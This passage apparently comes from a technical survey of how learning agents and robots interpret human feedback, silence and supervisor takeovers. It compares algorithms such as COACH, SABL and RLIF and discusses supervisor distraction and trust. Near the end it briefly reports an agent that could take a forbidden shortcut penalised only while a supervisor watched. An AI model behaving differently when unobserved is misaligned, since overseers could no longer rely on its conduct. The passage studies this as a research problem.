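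Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The gradient ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in this direction, punishment moves it in the opposite direction, and silence (f = 0) leaves it unchanged.

TAMER moves its prediction towards the teacher's response, so a zero lowers a high prediction. COACH multiplies its update by the response, so a zero and a missing response both have no effect, whether the teacher was content, distracted or gone. Even a small reward for staying still would have made the TurtleBot more likely to stay.

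MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train the robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed to learn the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise over time and varied its size, so the comparison shows what COACH can do with a trainer whose feedback suits it.

Silent steps can still contribute to learning in COACH, because a later response also applies to some of the steps before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and trained agents in Minecraft. The program stores short stretches of play for repeated training, each ending with a step that drew a response. The silent steps in a stretch share the praise or punishment given at its end. The program does not store steps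 after the teacher's last key press, so a long absence does not dilute the stored data.

### Do people really stop praising what an agent has mastered?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback depends on an agent's past behaviour. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a "bad" dog that walked straight across those squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and the rest saw a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

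Participants rated each move from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at zero. The first move of the third round averaged 9.8 among people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the alright dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good one. People therefore praised the move when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. This contradicts the assumption in TAMER and Advise that a teacher's judgement of an action does not depend on what the agent has been doing.

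The results fit the advantage formula less well in one respect. People who had watched the alright dog take the same detour twice punished it, but the formula predicts they would choose "Do Nothing", because a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found that people praise a learner less as it improves but don't stop entirely. In one experiment, 37 people trained a virtual dog over eight simulated days. The dog's movements were fixed in advance so that it seemed to improve, and it made no mistakes on days six and seven. Rewards for correct steps shrank as the dog improved but stayed above zero, even when its behaviour was perfect. Participants also judged the dog's ability accurately, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their ratings and its actual rate of good moves. COACH depends on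 this skill, because teachers must estimate the agent's policy from its behaviour to compare an action with that policy.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats an advantage as a more appropriate representation of human feedback than a reward. An advantage matches the direction in which people's feedback changes, but not the exact amounts. In COACH, praise that continues after the agent has mastered a task does little harm, since it only strengthens correct behaviour.

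A teacher who doesn't compare actions with past behaviour at all can cause more trouble. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that COACH can settle on a poor policy if the teacher rates only each action's immediate result, or marks each action as correct or not, because COACH leaves out the discount factor γ. Suppose one option gives a reward of 10 now, and another gives 4 now and 10 on the next step. With γ = 0.5, the second is worth 4 + 5 = 9, so the first is better, but COACH counts later rewards in full and ranks the second higher. Shah and colleagues proved that E-COACH, a modified version that includes the discount, converges under all three kinds of feedback.

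Part of their proof concerns a teacher who gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other, which in practice means praising every good move and staying silent after every mistake. A learner that ignores silent steps can still learn from this teacher, because praise makes the correct action more likely and so makes the others less likely. But it learns nothing until it first tries the correct action, even though the teacher's silence after each earlier mistake was a clear sign that the action was wrong.

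### A model of the teacher's silence

Loftin and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns from a trainer's silence. They started from dog training, where many trainers reward good behaviour with treats and rarely punish. A dog that gets no treat from such a trainer can conclude that it did something wrong. If the trainer only scolds, a dog that hears nothing should conclude that it did something right.

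The algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), describes a teacher with three numbers. The teacher misjudges whether an action is correct with probability e. After an action that seems correct, the teacher stays silent with probability m+ and otherwise praises. After an action that seems wrong, the teacher stays silent with probability m− and otherwise punishes. Silence can follow a correct action in two ways, because the teacher may judge it properly or by mistake take it for a wrong one, and the same holds for a wrong action:

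P(silence | correct) = (1 − e) m+ + e m−

P(silence | wrong) = e m+ + (1 − e) m−

For a teacher who usually praises good actions and ignores bad ones, with e = 0.05, m+ = 0.1 and m− = 0.9, the probabilities are:

| Response | After a correct action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Punishment | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| Silence | 0.14 | 0.86 |

This teacher responds to 86% of correct actions and only 14% of wrong ones, so a single response rate L cannot describe the teacher's behavior. The Advise formula could leave L out because it assumed the same rate for correct and wrong actions.

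SABL keeps a probability for each action that it is the correct one in the current situation. After each step, it multiplies every probability by the chance of the observed response if that action were the correct one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It always takes the action with the highest probability. Suppose there are four actions, the learner has no initial preference, and the teacher is the one in the table above:

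| What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Agent takes A, silence | 5% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Agent takes B, silence | 7% | 7% | 43% | 43% |
| Agent takes C, praise | 1% | 1% | 93% | 5% |

After the first silence, A's weight is 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035, and each other action's is 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four, 0.68, gives the percentages in the second row. A learner that skipped silent steps would still have had all four actions at 25% before the praise, and C at 86% after it. If the teacher had also stayed silent after C, D would have risen to 67%, even though the teacher had never pressed a key.

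Silence from this teacher is weaker evidence than a key press. Praise is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, while silence is about 6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one. Silence would be as informative as praise only if the teacher praised every action that seemed correct, because silence would then always mean that the action had seemed wrong.

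If m+ and m− are equal, silence leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in Advise. A learner is therefore right to skip silent steps when the teacher's silence doesn't depend on the quality of the action.

A wrong assumption about the teacher can be worse than no assumption. Suppose the teacher ignores mistakes, but the learner assumes a teacher who ignores good actions, with m+ = 0.9 and m− = 0.1. The learner takes action A, which is wrong, and the teacher stays silent. The learner treats the silence as approval and raises its probability that A is correct from 25% to 67%. If it takes A again and the teacher is silent again, which is likely, the probability rises to 93%. Only an explicit punishment can correct the mistake, and this teacher rarely punishes.

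Giving silence a fixed numerical value doesn't solve the problem either. For a teacher who only punishes, a designer could have an averaging learner such as M+0 count silence as a small reward, say 0.5. But if the teacher has praised an action before, each silence lowers the action's average from 1 towards 0.5, even though the designer meant silence as approval. With SABL, the probability for the action rises with every silence.

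### Inferring the teacher's habits

Because a designer rarely knows m+ and m− in advance, Loftin and colleagues developed a second version, I-SABL (inferring SABL), which estimates them during training. Explicit responses eventually reveal the correct action in some situations. The program can then check how often the teacher stayed silent there after correct actions and after wrong ones, and use those rates to interpret silence in situations where the teacher has said little.

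The program doesn't settle on one pair of values. It considers every combination of m+ and m− between 0 and 1, and gives each one a weight according to how well it explains the training so far. In each situation, every action then gets a score:

score = a × (praises − punishments) + b × silences

The weight a depends on the teacher's error rate, and b depends on how much more likely silence is after a correct action than after a wrong one, averaged over the possible habits. Silence counts in an action's favour if b is positive and against it if b is negative. If the learner knew the habits of the teacher in the table above, a would be ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and b would be ln(0.14/0.86) = −1.82.

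The scores and the habits depend on each other, so the program alternates between estimating each. It starts with a random guess at the correct policy, works out which habits would explain the teacher's responses if that guess were right, and rescores every action. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. Statisticians call this expectation maximisation.

### How people use silence

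Loftin and colleagues studied teachers' habits by having people train a virtual dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session when the dog seemed to have learned. The dog's move had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so each response concerned a single choice.

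Loftin and colleagues sorted the sessions by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. The table covers their two studies with volunteers and the first three of their eight studies with paid participants from Mechanical Turk:

| Strategy | Usually responds to | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Correct and wrong actions | 93 | 446 |
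| Reward-focused | Correct actions only | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Wrong actions only | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Neither | 3 | 10 |

More than half of the volunteer sessions were reward-focused, compared with 11% on Mechanical Turk. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training groups, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards. The Mechanical Turk participants earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond more. The Mechanical Turk counts also leave out sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task, which may exclude some of the least active teachers.

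Hardly anyone in either group relied mainly on punishment, the strategy in which silence implies approval. People used it in only 10 of 746 sessions, so a designer would seldom have been right to treat silence as approval in this task. Silence implied mild disapproval far more often, but that was the usual pattern only among the volunteers.

Loftin and colleagues expected people to be more willing to punish an object than a pet, but found no significant change in strategies when they replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow. When the dog cried out after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 8% to 15% when it made no sound, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

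The categories are broad. A teacher who responds to 95% of wrong actions and 55% of correct ones counts as balanced, but silence from this teacher is still evidence that the action was correct. I-SABL can use the difference between the two rates because it estimates them instead of assigning the teacher to a category.

### Does interpreting silence help?

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with M−0 and M+0. SABL learned the correct action for all twelve rat positions in 53% of sessions, M−0 in 17% and M+0 in 19%. These results do not show that interpreting silence helps, because SABL was set to assume a balanced teacher, with m+ equal to m−, and so ignored silent steps as M−0 did.

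SABL's advantage must therefore have come from how it handled explicit responses. It treated each one as evidence about which action was correct, while the other two averaged the responses as numbers. The other two also added up every key press after an action, whereas SABL counted only the last, which let a teacher correct a mistake immediately.

The same study compared skipping silent steps with counting them as zeros and found almost no difference, at 17% and 19%. This doesn't show that zeros are safe in general, because teachers ended these sessions when they thought the dog had learned, so there was no long silence in which zeros could lower a correct action's average.

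The second volunteer study is the most direct test of interpreting silence, because it compared I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignored silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). The two took about the same number of steps to get half or three quarters of the positions right. I-SABL did better only later, as one would expect if it first needed explicit responses to learn the teacher's habits.

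Only 26 people completed at least one session in this study, and they were an unusually favourable group for a learner that interprets silence. Dog trainers were much more common than in the first study, and teachers began 62 of the 83 sessions with a reward-focused strategy. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues say this is why SABL, which ignored the many silent steps, learned more slowly than before. Teachers like those on Mechanical Turk, who mostly responded to everything, would leave less silence to interpret and probably less to gain from interpreting it.

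Loftin and colleagues also tested simulated teachers in a 15 × 15 grid, where the learner had to work out which of 192 possible policies the teacher had in mind. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner favoured the right one. "Failed" means the learner did not learn the right policy in most runs.

| Learner | Balanced teacher | Reward-focused teacher | Punishment-focused teacher |
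|---|---|---|---|
| SABL, ignoring silence | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, silence means wrong | 67 | 65 | Failed |
| SABL, silence means correct | 66 | Failed | 51 |
| I-SABL, habits inferred | 44 | 69 | 76 |

Learners that ignored silence always learned eventually, but took more than twice as long when the teacher mainly rewarded or mainly punished. Learners that assumed the opposite of the teacher's actual habit usually didn't learn at all. I-SABL came close to the best result with the balanced and reward-focused teachers, but took about 50% longer than the best learner with the punishment-focused teacher.

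I-SABL also required less effort from the teacher. With the punishment-focused teacher, it needed about 15 explicit responses, compared with 37 for the learner that ignored silence. As the agent improved, this teacher had fewer mistakes to punish, and I-SABL could treat the silence as confirmation that its actions were correct.

These simulated teachers followed SABL's own model exactly, with fixed habits and a known error rate of 0.05. Real teachers vary more. Loftin and colleagues used explicit responses to estimate an average error rate of 0.085 among the volunteers and 0.034 in one of the Mechanical Turk studies. They could not measure misjudgements that led to silence.

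### When the meaning of silence changes

SABL assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout training. In the first volunteer study, teachers' habits were the same in the first and second halves of 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 10 of 144 sessions, was from mainly rewarding to responding to everything. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these teachers began to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly right, to preserve what it had learned.

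Some changes would not show up in that comparison. One participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only some of them at random, and ignored mistakes throughout. Early on, silence from this person meant that the dog had made a mistake. Later it was much weaker evidence of one, because correct moves often got no response either.

MacGlashan and colleagues expect praise to fade as the agent improves, and this could mislead a learner that interprets silence. With the weights worked out above, each praise adds 2.94 to an action's score and each silence subtracts 1.82. If a teacher praises a correct action ten times and then stops responding because they are satisfied, 17 silent steps are enough to push the action's score below zero. The problem is milder with M+0, because its averages shrink towards zero but never cross it.

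I-SABL can partly adjust when a teacher's habits change, because it keeps re-estimating them. As silence after correct actions becomes more common, its estimate of m+ rises and each silence counts for less. But it gives early and late steps equal weight, so a long record of frequent praise delays the adjustment. Loftin and colleagues suggested extending the model to allow for changing habits, but did not test this. COACH avoids misreading silence by leaving the policy unchanged on silent steps, so it also learns nothing from a mistake the teacher ignores.

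### Silence as approval

A designer could also try to settle what silence means by telling teachers in advance. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015) with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after each move to give the volunteers time to respond, but they still gave no response to 30% of moves on average.

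Every volunteer first judged two videos without any instructions about silence. Half were then told that Pac-Man would treat silence as meaning it had made no mistake. They were to press "bad" for any move that could have been better, stay silent when play was reasonably good, and press "correct" only when they were sure a move was the best. The other half were told that Pac-Man would treat silence as meaning it could have done better. They were to press "correct" for reasonably good moves, stay silent when play was not very good, and press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same two videos, so the moves were equivalent but looked new.

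Cederborg and colleagues gave each set of labels to a learner that combined Q-learning with the Advise formula, using C = 0.7. The table shows its average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards, before they gave silence any meaning in the learner:

| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
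| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant "good" made their labels less useful, while telling them it meant "bad" made almost no difference. The learner probably lost many helpful labels because the first group no longer had to praise ordinary good moves. The margins of error are small, at about 1 to 6 points for the human teachers, but they understate how much the scores might change with other people because they come from running the learner 30 times on each person's labels.

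Cederborg and colleagues then had the learner count each silent step as a label. Counting silence as "good" improved learning from the labels people had given without special instructions. When people had been told that silence meant "bad", counting it as "good" still worked better than counting it as "bad". One explanation they offer is that people naturally use silence as approval, and that this tendency is too strong for instructions to change.

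The choice of videos offers a simpler explanation. The experimenters had played the games themselves and won some of them, whereas a random player almost always dies, so the moves in the videos were better than random. With C = 0.7, one "good" label raises the probability that a move is good from 50% to 70%. Counting silence as "good" therefore makes the learner favor the experimenters' moves over moves it has not seen, which would help even if the teachers' silence had nothing to do with the quality of the moves.

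Cederborg and colleagues checked for this by labelling every move in the videos "good", and then every move "bad". The all-good labels led to significantly better learning, although they contained no human judgement. The researchers acknowledge that this explains part of their result, and that separating the two explanations would take experiments in tasks with different shares of good and bad moves. Another test would be to count silence as "good" only for moves that are no better than random, because copying those moves brings no benefit.

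The result is therefore compatible with the reward-focused habits of Loftin's volunteers. Suppose 90% of the moves in a video are good and the teacher, as in the earlier table, praises most good moves and ignores most bad ones. By Bayes' rule, silence after a move lowers the chance that it was good from 90% to 59%. "Good" is still the better guess because good moves are so common. If only half the moves were good, silence would lower the chance to 14%, and "bad" would be the better guess.

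## What does it mean when a supervisor could take over and does not?

A robot's teacher is often a supervisor who watches it work and takes control only when something goes wrong. The supervisor steers the robot out of trouble with a wheel, a joystick or a 3D mouse, then hands control back. An intervention shows that the supervisor disliked what the robot was doing, and it also shows what the supervisor did instead. The supervisor does not intervene on most steps, and a learning program can either ignore these steps or treat them as a sign that the robot was doing well enough.

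The case for treating silence as approval is stronger here than in the earlier experiments with key presses, because a supervisor who lets a car drive into a wall has a damaged car, while a teacher who lets a bad move pass in Pac-Man loses nothing. The inference still depends on the supervisor seeing the problem, being able to act in time, and thinking that taking over is worth the effort.

### Expert Intervention Learning

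The simplest way to learn from interventions is to copy the corrections. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) trains the robot to imitate what the supervisor did while in control, and discards every step the robot took by itself. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also uses the steps that HG-DAgger discards.

EIL assumes that the supervisor considers some actions in some states good enough, even if the supervisor would have acted differently. The supervisor leaves the robot alone while it keeps to these, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it departs from them.

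After each run, the program sorts the steps into three groups. Those shortly before a takeover are bad, the robot's earlier steps are good enough, and the steps under human control are examples to copy. The program then fits a score Q(s, a), and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. This Q is a cost, unlike the Q-values of earlier sections, and it does not add up future rewards. It has to satisfy three constraints, where B is a fixed threshold:

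- for a good-enough step, Q(s, a) ≤ B
- for a bad step, Q(s, a) > B
- for a step under human control, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′

The program penalises each violation by its size. With B = 0, a good-enough step that scores 3 adds a penalty of 3, and one that scores −2 adds nothing. The program adjusts the score to reduce the total penalty over all the runs so far, and the robot drives again with the new score. Silence therefore only sets an upper limit on an action's score. Once the score is below that limit, further silent steps don't change it, so a long silence cannot make a good action look worse, as it does when a program averages in zeros.

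*Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL; Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong when a robot only copies corrections. A robot can go left or right at a junction, and going left always leads to a state where the supervisor takes over and demonstrates a recovery. HG-DAgger can learn to imitate the recovery perfectly and still go left every time, because its training data doesn't label the left turn as the cause of the trouble. EIL marks the left turn as bad. It can also learn from an emergency-stop button, since EIL's first two constraints don't require a correction.

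### A minute of driving

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short paths at each step. They marked the 15 steps before each takeover as bad, because the car planned 15 steps ahead and had usually been heading for trouble for about that long.

In a test with a human supervisor, the car learned to take a right turn without collisions after 1,120 steps. The supervisor drove for 311 of these, or about one minute. With HG-DAgger, the car learned to do this after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control. A car that learned only from full demonstrations still had collisions after 1,680 steps.

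At the end of training, the car steered much more smoothly with EIL than with HG-DAgger. Its jerkiness score was 0.0135, against 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger had learned mostly from sudden recoveries, so its car weaved from side to side, while EIL also had examples of ordinary driving from the steps the human did not correct. In simulation, EIL also needed the fewest steps under human control.

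The one-minute figure leaves out the other 809 steps, when the supervisor had to watch and stay ready to take over.

Spencer and colleagues also varied how strict a simulated supervisor was. A very strict one took over so often that the car rarely experienced its own mistakes, which slowed learning. A very tolerant one almost never took over, and the car failed to learn. In a separate racing game, where the simulated supervisor often judged similar-looking states differently, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. The human supervisor of the model car was told to intervene as consistently as possible, so this test shows how EIL performs when its main assumption is close to true.

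### A takeover as a penalty

EIL still copies the supervisor's corrections, which may be poor. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid getting that close, not to brake hard at the last moment. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, uses the decision to intervene as its only reward. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0.

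The robot learns to choose actions that make takeovers rare. A step without a takeover gets a reward of zero, the highest possible, so RLIF treats it as fully approved. The Q-values also penalize earlier actions that lead to a takeover, with a smaller penalty the further away the takeover is. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads straight to a takeover has a Q-value of −1, while one that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a Q-value of about −0.35. EIL, by contrast, needs a fixed cut-off between good and bad steps.

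Luo, Dong and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated supervisors who could judge the robot's actions better than they could control it. These supervisors usually took over with 95% probability when their own action would have been clearly better, and with 5% probability otherwise. The table shows results with the least skilled supervisors, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
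|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With informative takeovers, the robots far outperformed their supervisors. In the first two tasks, most of the benefit disappeared when takeovers came at random. The hopping robot still scored 75 with random takeovers, so not all of its success came from their timing.

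Luo, Dong and colleagues also proved an upper limit on how far RLIF can fall short of the best policy. The limit depends on whichever is better, the supervisor's skill at the controls or the supervisor's judgement of when to take over. For DAgger, the family of copying methods that includes HG-DAgger, the limit depends on skill alone. The proof assumes that takeovers follow bad actions in the same way as in the simulations.

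In a test with a human operator, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It reached 100% success in 20 minutes, including pauses and resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds of training.

### Corrections as training data

A third approach does not use the timing of takeovers as feedback. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, in which the robot receives a reward when a separate program detects from camera images that the task is complete. A step that the supervisor leaves uncorrected therefore counts as neither approved nor disapproved.

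HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations and also receives every correction. The other holds the robot's own steps and a second copy of the corrections. Each round of training draws half its data from each store, so human actions strongly influence training even when they are rare. The robot can still learn to outperform its supervisor, because the reward depends on completing the task.

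Robots trained this way reached 100% success at inserting computer parts and assembling the panels of an IKEA shelf, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. On the same tasks, robots that only imitated people succeeded between 26% and 95% of the time. Operators intervened often at first and less as the robot improved.

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these can make the program overestimate the robot's prospects. Suppose a robot drops a part, and the operator picks it up and finishes the job. Reinforcement learning passes credit back from the success to earlier steps, so the program can come to treat dropping the part as a step towards success. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system called TORL-VLA that addresses this by not crediting the robot's earlier actions for success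 that follows a takeover.

### Learning from imperfect corrections

Work since late 2025 has focused on corrections that are helpful but suboptimal. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, use the consistency of human actions as a guide to their quality. Their method, SiLRI, estimates the average human action in each state and how much people's actions vary there. The robot has to stay close to the average where people act consistently, but relies more on reinforcement learning where their actions vary, as when threading a loop over a small hook.

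In eight tasks on real robots, SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. It learned to hang a decorative knot with 100% success after an hour, while HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. Zhao and colleagues found that correcting every small mistake made the robot too dependent on help, so they gave operators rules for when to intervene. An operator who follows such rules will deliberately leave some mistakes uncorrected.

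Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat each takeover as a preference for the human's action over the one the robot had proposed. A gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the program learns for each state, controls how strongly this preference affects the robot. In states where a person took over, the target for the gate is

σ( Q(s, human action) − Q(s, robot's current action) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the human's action is worth 2 more than the robot's, the target is 0.88. If it is worth 2 less, because the robot has since learned something better, the target is 0.12. On steps without a takeover, the program pushes the gate towards zero. Silence therefore means that there is no human preference to follow, and the robot learns from the task's reward alone.

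*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws more information from the timing of takeovers. It learns a reference action for each state from successful human behaviour, then ranks up to ten of the actions the robot took before each takeover as worse than the reference actions. Operators can also mark a state as unrecoverable, an explicit judgement that a takeover alone doesn't provide, and the program then predicts failure from that state.

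The table shows success rates, in percent, after training and without human help. Each group of tasks comes from the study that introduced the method in the first column.

| Study | Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | Push a T-shaped block | 53 | 27 | 67 | (SiLRI) |
| | Hang a knot | 53 | 0 | 100 | (SiLRI) |
| OHP-RL | Press a bell | 64 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
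| | Push a ball | 26 | 36 | 46 | 70 |
| | Move a sandbag | 12 | 16 | 66 | 68 |
| ReF-HIL | Push a T-shaped block | 87 | 17 | 55 | 100 |
| | Unscrew a cap | 77 | 2 | 37 | 100 |
| | Fit a gear | 38 | 7 | 10 | 95 |
| | Insert a plug | 5 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| | Route two cables | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The new method did best in every study, but results for older methods varied widely between studies. SiLRI beat HG-DAgger at pushing a T-shaped block in its own study but lost to it in the ReF-HIL study. HIL-SERL reached 100% success on difficult assembly tasks in its original study but failed completely at inserting a plug. The robots, starting positions and training times differed, so the table is better evidence that each new method can work than of how much it improves on older ones.

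ReF-HIL first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. By the end of plug insertion training, the operator no longer needed to intervene. OHP-RL needed fewer interventions during training than its competitors. When operators on the sandbag task moved the robot only to a safe area instead of towards the goal, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. This suggests that OHP-RL depends less on exactly how the operator corrects the robot.

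### When people actually take over

EIL and RLIF both assume that takeovers follow bad actions. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-OIL*. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks, producing about 200,000 steps of data. To judge each action, the researchers trained a separate program on each task until it could estimate how good any state or action was.

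The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, but it had made less progress over the preceding steps. Participants usually took over after the robot had stalled or moved further from finishing the task, when they judged that it was failing or making too little progress. If their instructions used similar words, the wording may have encouraged this pattern.

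Teegavarapu and colleagues then tried to predict takeovers in data they had set aside. One model predicted a takeover when progress over several steps fell below a threshold, and another when the robot's latest action was poor. The progress model predicted 61% of the takeovers that occurred, and the action model 45%. But only 17.5% of the takeovers the progress model predicted happened, compared with 11% for the action model. Even when a robot appeared to have stalled, people usually did not take over at that moment, so a single uncorrected step is weak evidence that the robot was doing well.

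A takeover is not firm evidence that the robot's action was bad, either. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, and 30% of the stretches under human control left the robot further from its goal. GAINS, another 2026 method, is designed for such inconsistent interventions.

Teegavarapu and colleagues propose Q-OIL, a method that gives a small bonus to actions taken under human control to encourage the robot to explore similar ones. A separate estimate of the task reward keeps this bonus from spreading to the mistakes that came before the takeover. As takeovers become rare, the bonus loses its influence. Uncorrected steps get no bonus, but the method treats them as neither approved nor disapproved.

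In tests on a real robot arm, Q-OIL had success rates 10% to 50% higher than other methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. In another test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With Q-OIL, it succeeded in 50% of attempts after 17 takeovers that covered 18% of training steps. With a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning, it never succeeded, despite 36 takeovers that covered 25% of steps.

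When four people supervised training in two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Its successes in simulation had relied on supervisors who reacted to single bad actions. The short training time may also have contributed, since HIL-SERL failed too.

### Why a supervisor may not act

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective supervision. The supervisor must be able to change the outcome, know what is happening, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. If any of these is missing, the supervisor may leave a bad action uncorrected.

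Distraction can make the absence of a takeover much weaker evidence that a step was good. Suppose 20% of a robot's steps are bad, and an attentive supervisor takes over after 90% of bad steps and 2% of good ones. A step without a takeover then has a 2.5% chance of being bad. If the supervisor looks away half the time, the chance rises to 12%. With a better robot that makes bad moves on only 5% of steps, the chance under the same half-attentive supervisor is just 2.8%, but 55% of the bad steps still pass as good.

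Trust can have the same effect, and it tends to grow as the robot improves. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI systems, participants checked the output less after repeated success, under time pressure and when little was at stake. One participant said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of the situation and become less able to step in. Neither paper is about robot training, but both suggest that a supervisor's silence becomes a less reliable sign of approval as interventions become rarer.

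*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) predicts when a person will take over from a robot that collects objects, based on the person's trust in the robot and engagement in a second task. Trust fell after failures and takeovers, and rose when the robot asked for help. A learner could use such a model to give less weight to non-intervention by a trusting or busy supervisor, but none of the seven intervention methods described above does so.

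Spencer and colleagues leave trust and the supervisor's state of mind to future work, and acknowledge that their method still requires an alert supervisor. They suggest that a Bayesian approach like SABL's, which estimates a teacher's habits, could help decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Luo, Dong and colleagues say that RLIF needs only a link between takeovers and bad actions, which they consider a mild assumption. Their simulated supervisors miss some mistakes, but at a fixed rate that doesn't rise with trust or fatigue. MILE, which Teegavarapu and colleagues describe, comes closer to modelling trust because it accounts for what the supervisor expects the robot to do.

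Sometimes a supervisor sees the problem but cannot intervene usefully. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. Live corrections were impractical for this movement, so they gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead. Under RLIF's rules, every failed attempt at such a task would have received the best possible reward, because no one would have intervened.

The same would happen if RLIF kept learning after its supervisor had left. The method in *Parenting* (2019) avoids this by giving no signal for actions nobody has viewed. In one test, an agent in a small grid could take a forbidden shortcut, which carried a penalty only while a supervisor was present. After training with the supervisor present, the agent kept to the permitted route in 96 of 100 unsupervised trials and ran into a wall in the other four.

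HIL-SERL, SiLRI, OHP-RL and Q-OIL largely avoid the problem because their reward comes from completing the task. But they need a reliable way to detect success, and this can make the operator's silence matter again. In SiLRI, operators press a foot pedal when the success detector makes a mistake, and the detector learns from the corrected labels. If an inattentive operator misses a false success, the robot receives a reward for failing.

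## How can late feedback be matched to the right action?

In Knox and Stone's version of Mountain Car, the agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds. People need at least 200 milliseconds to react to what they see. By the time a trainer pressed a key, the agent had already moved on to a later action, so a program that applied each response to the current action would always match it to the wrong one. Slowing down a simulation would give trainers more time, but it may change the task, and a real helicopter can't be slowed down in the same way.

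### Sharing a response among recent actions

TAMER's remedy is to share each response among several recent actions. The program starts with a probability distribution f over the delay between an action and the trainer's response to it. It assumes that each response is meant for one action, and works out the probability that each recent action was the target. This probability is the action's credit:

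credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the action ended to the time since it began

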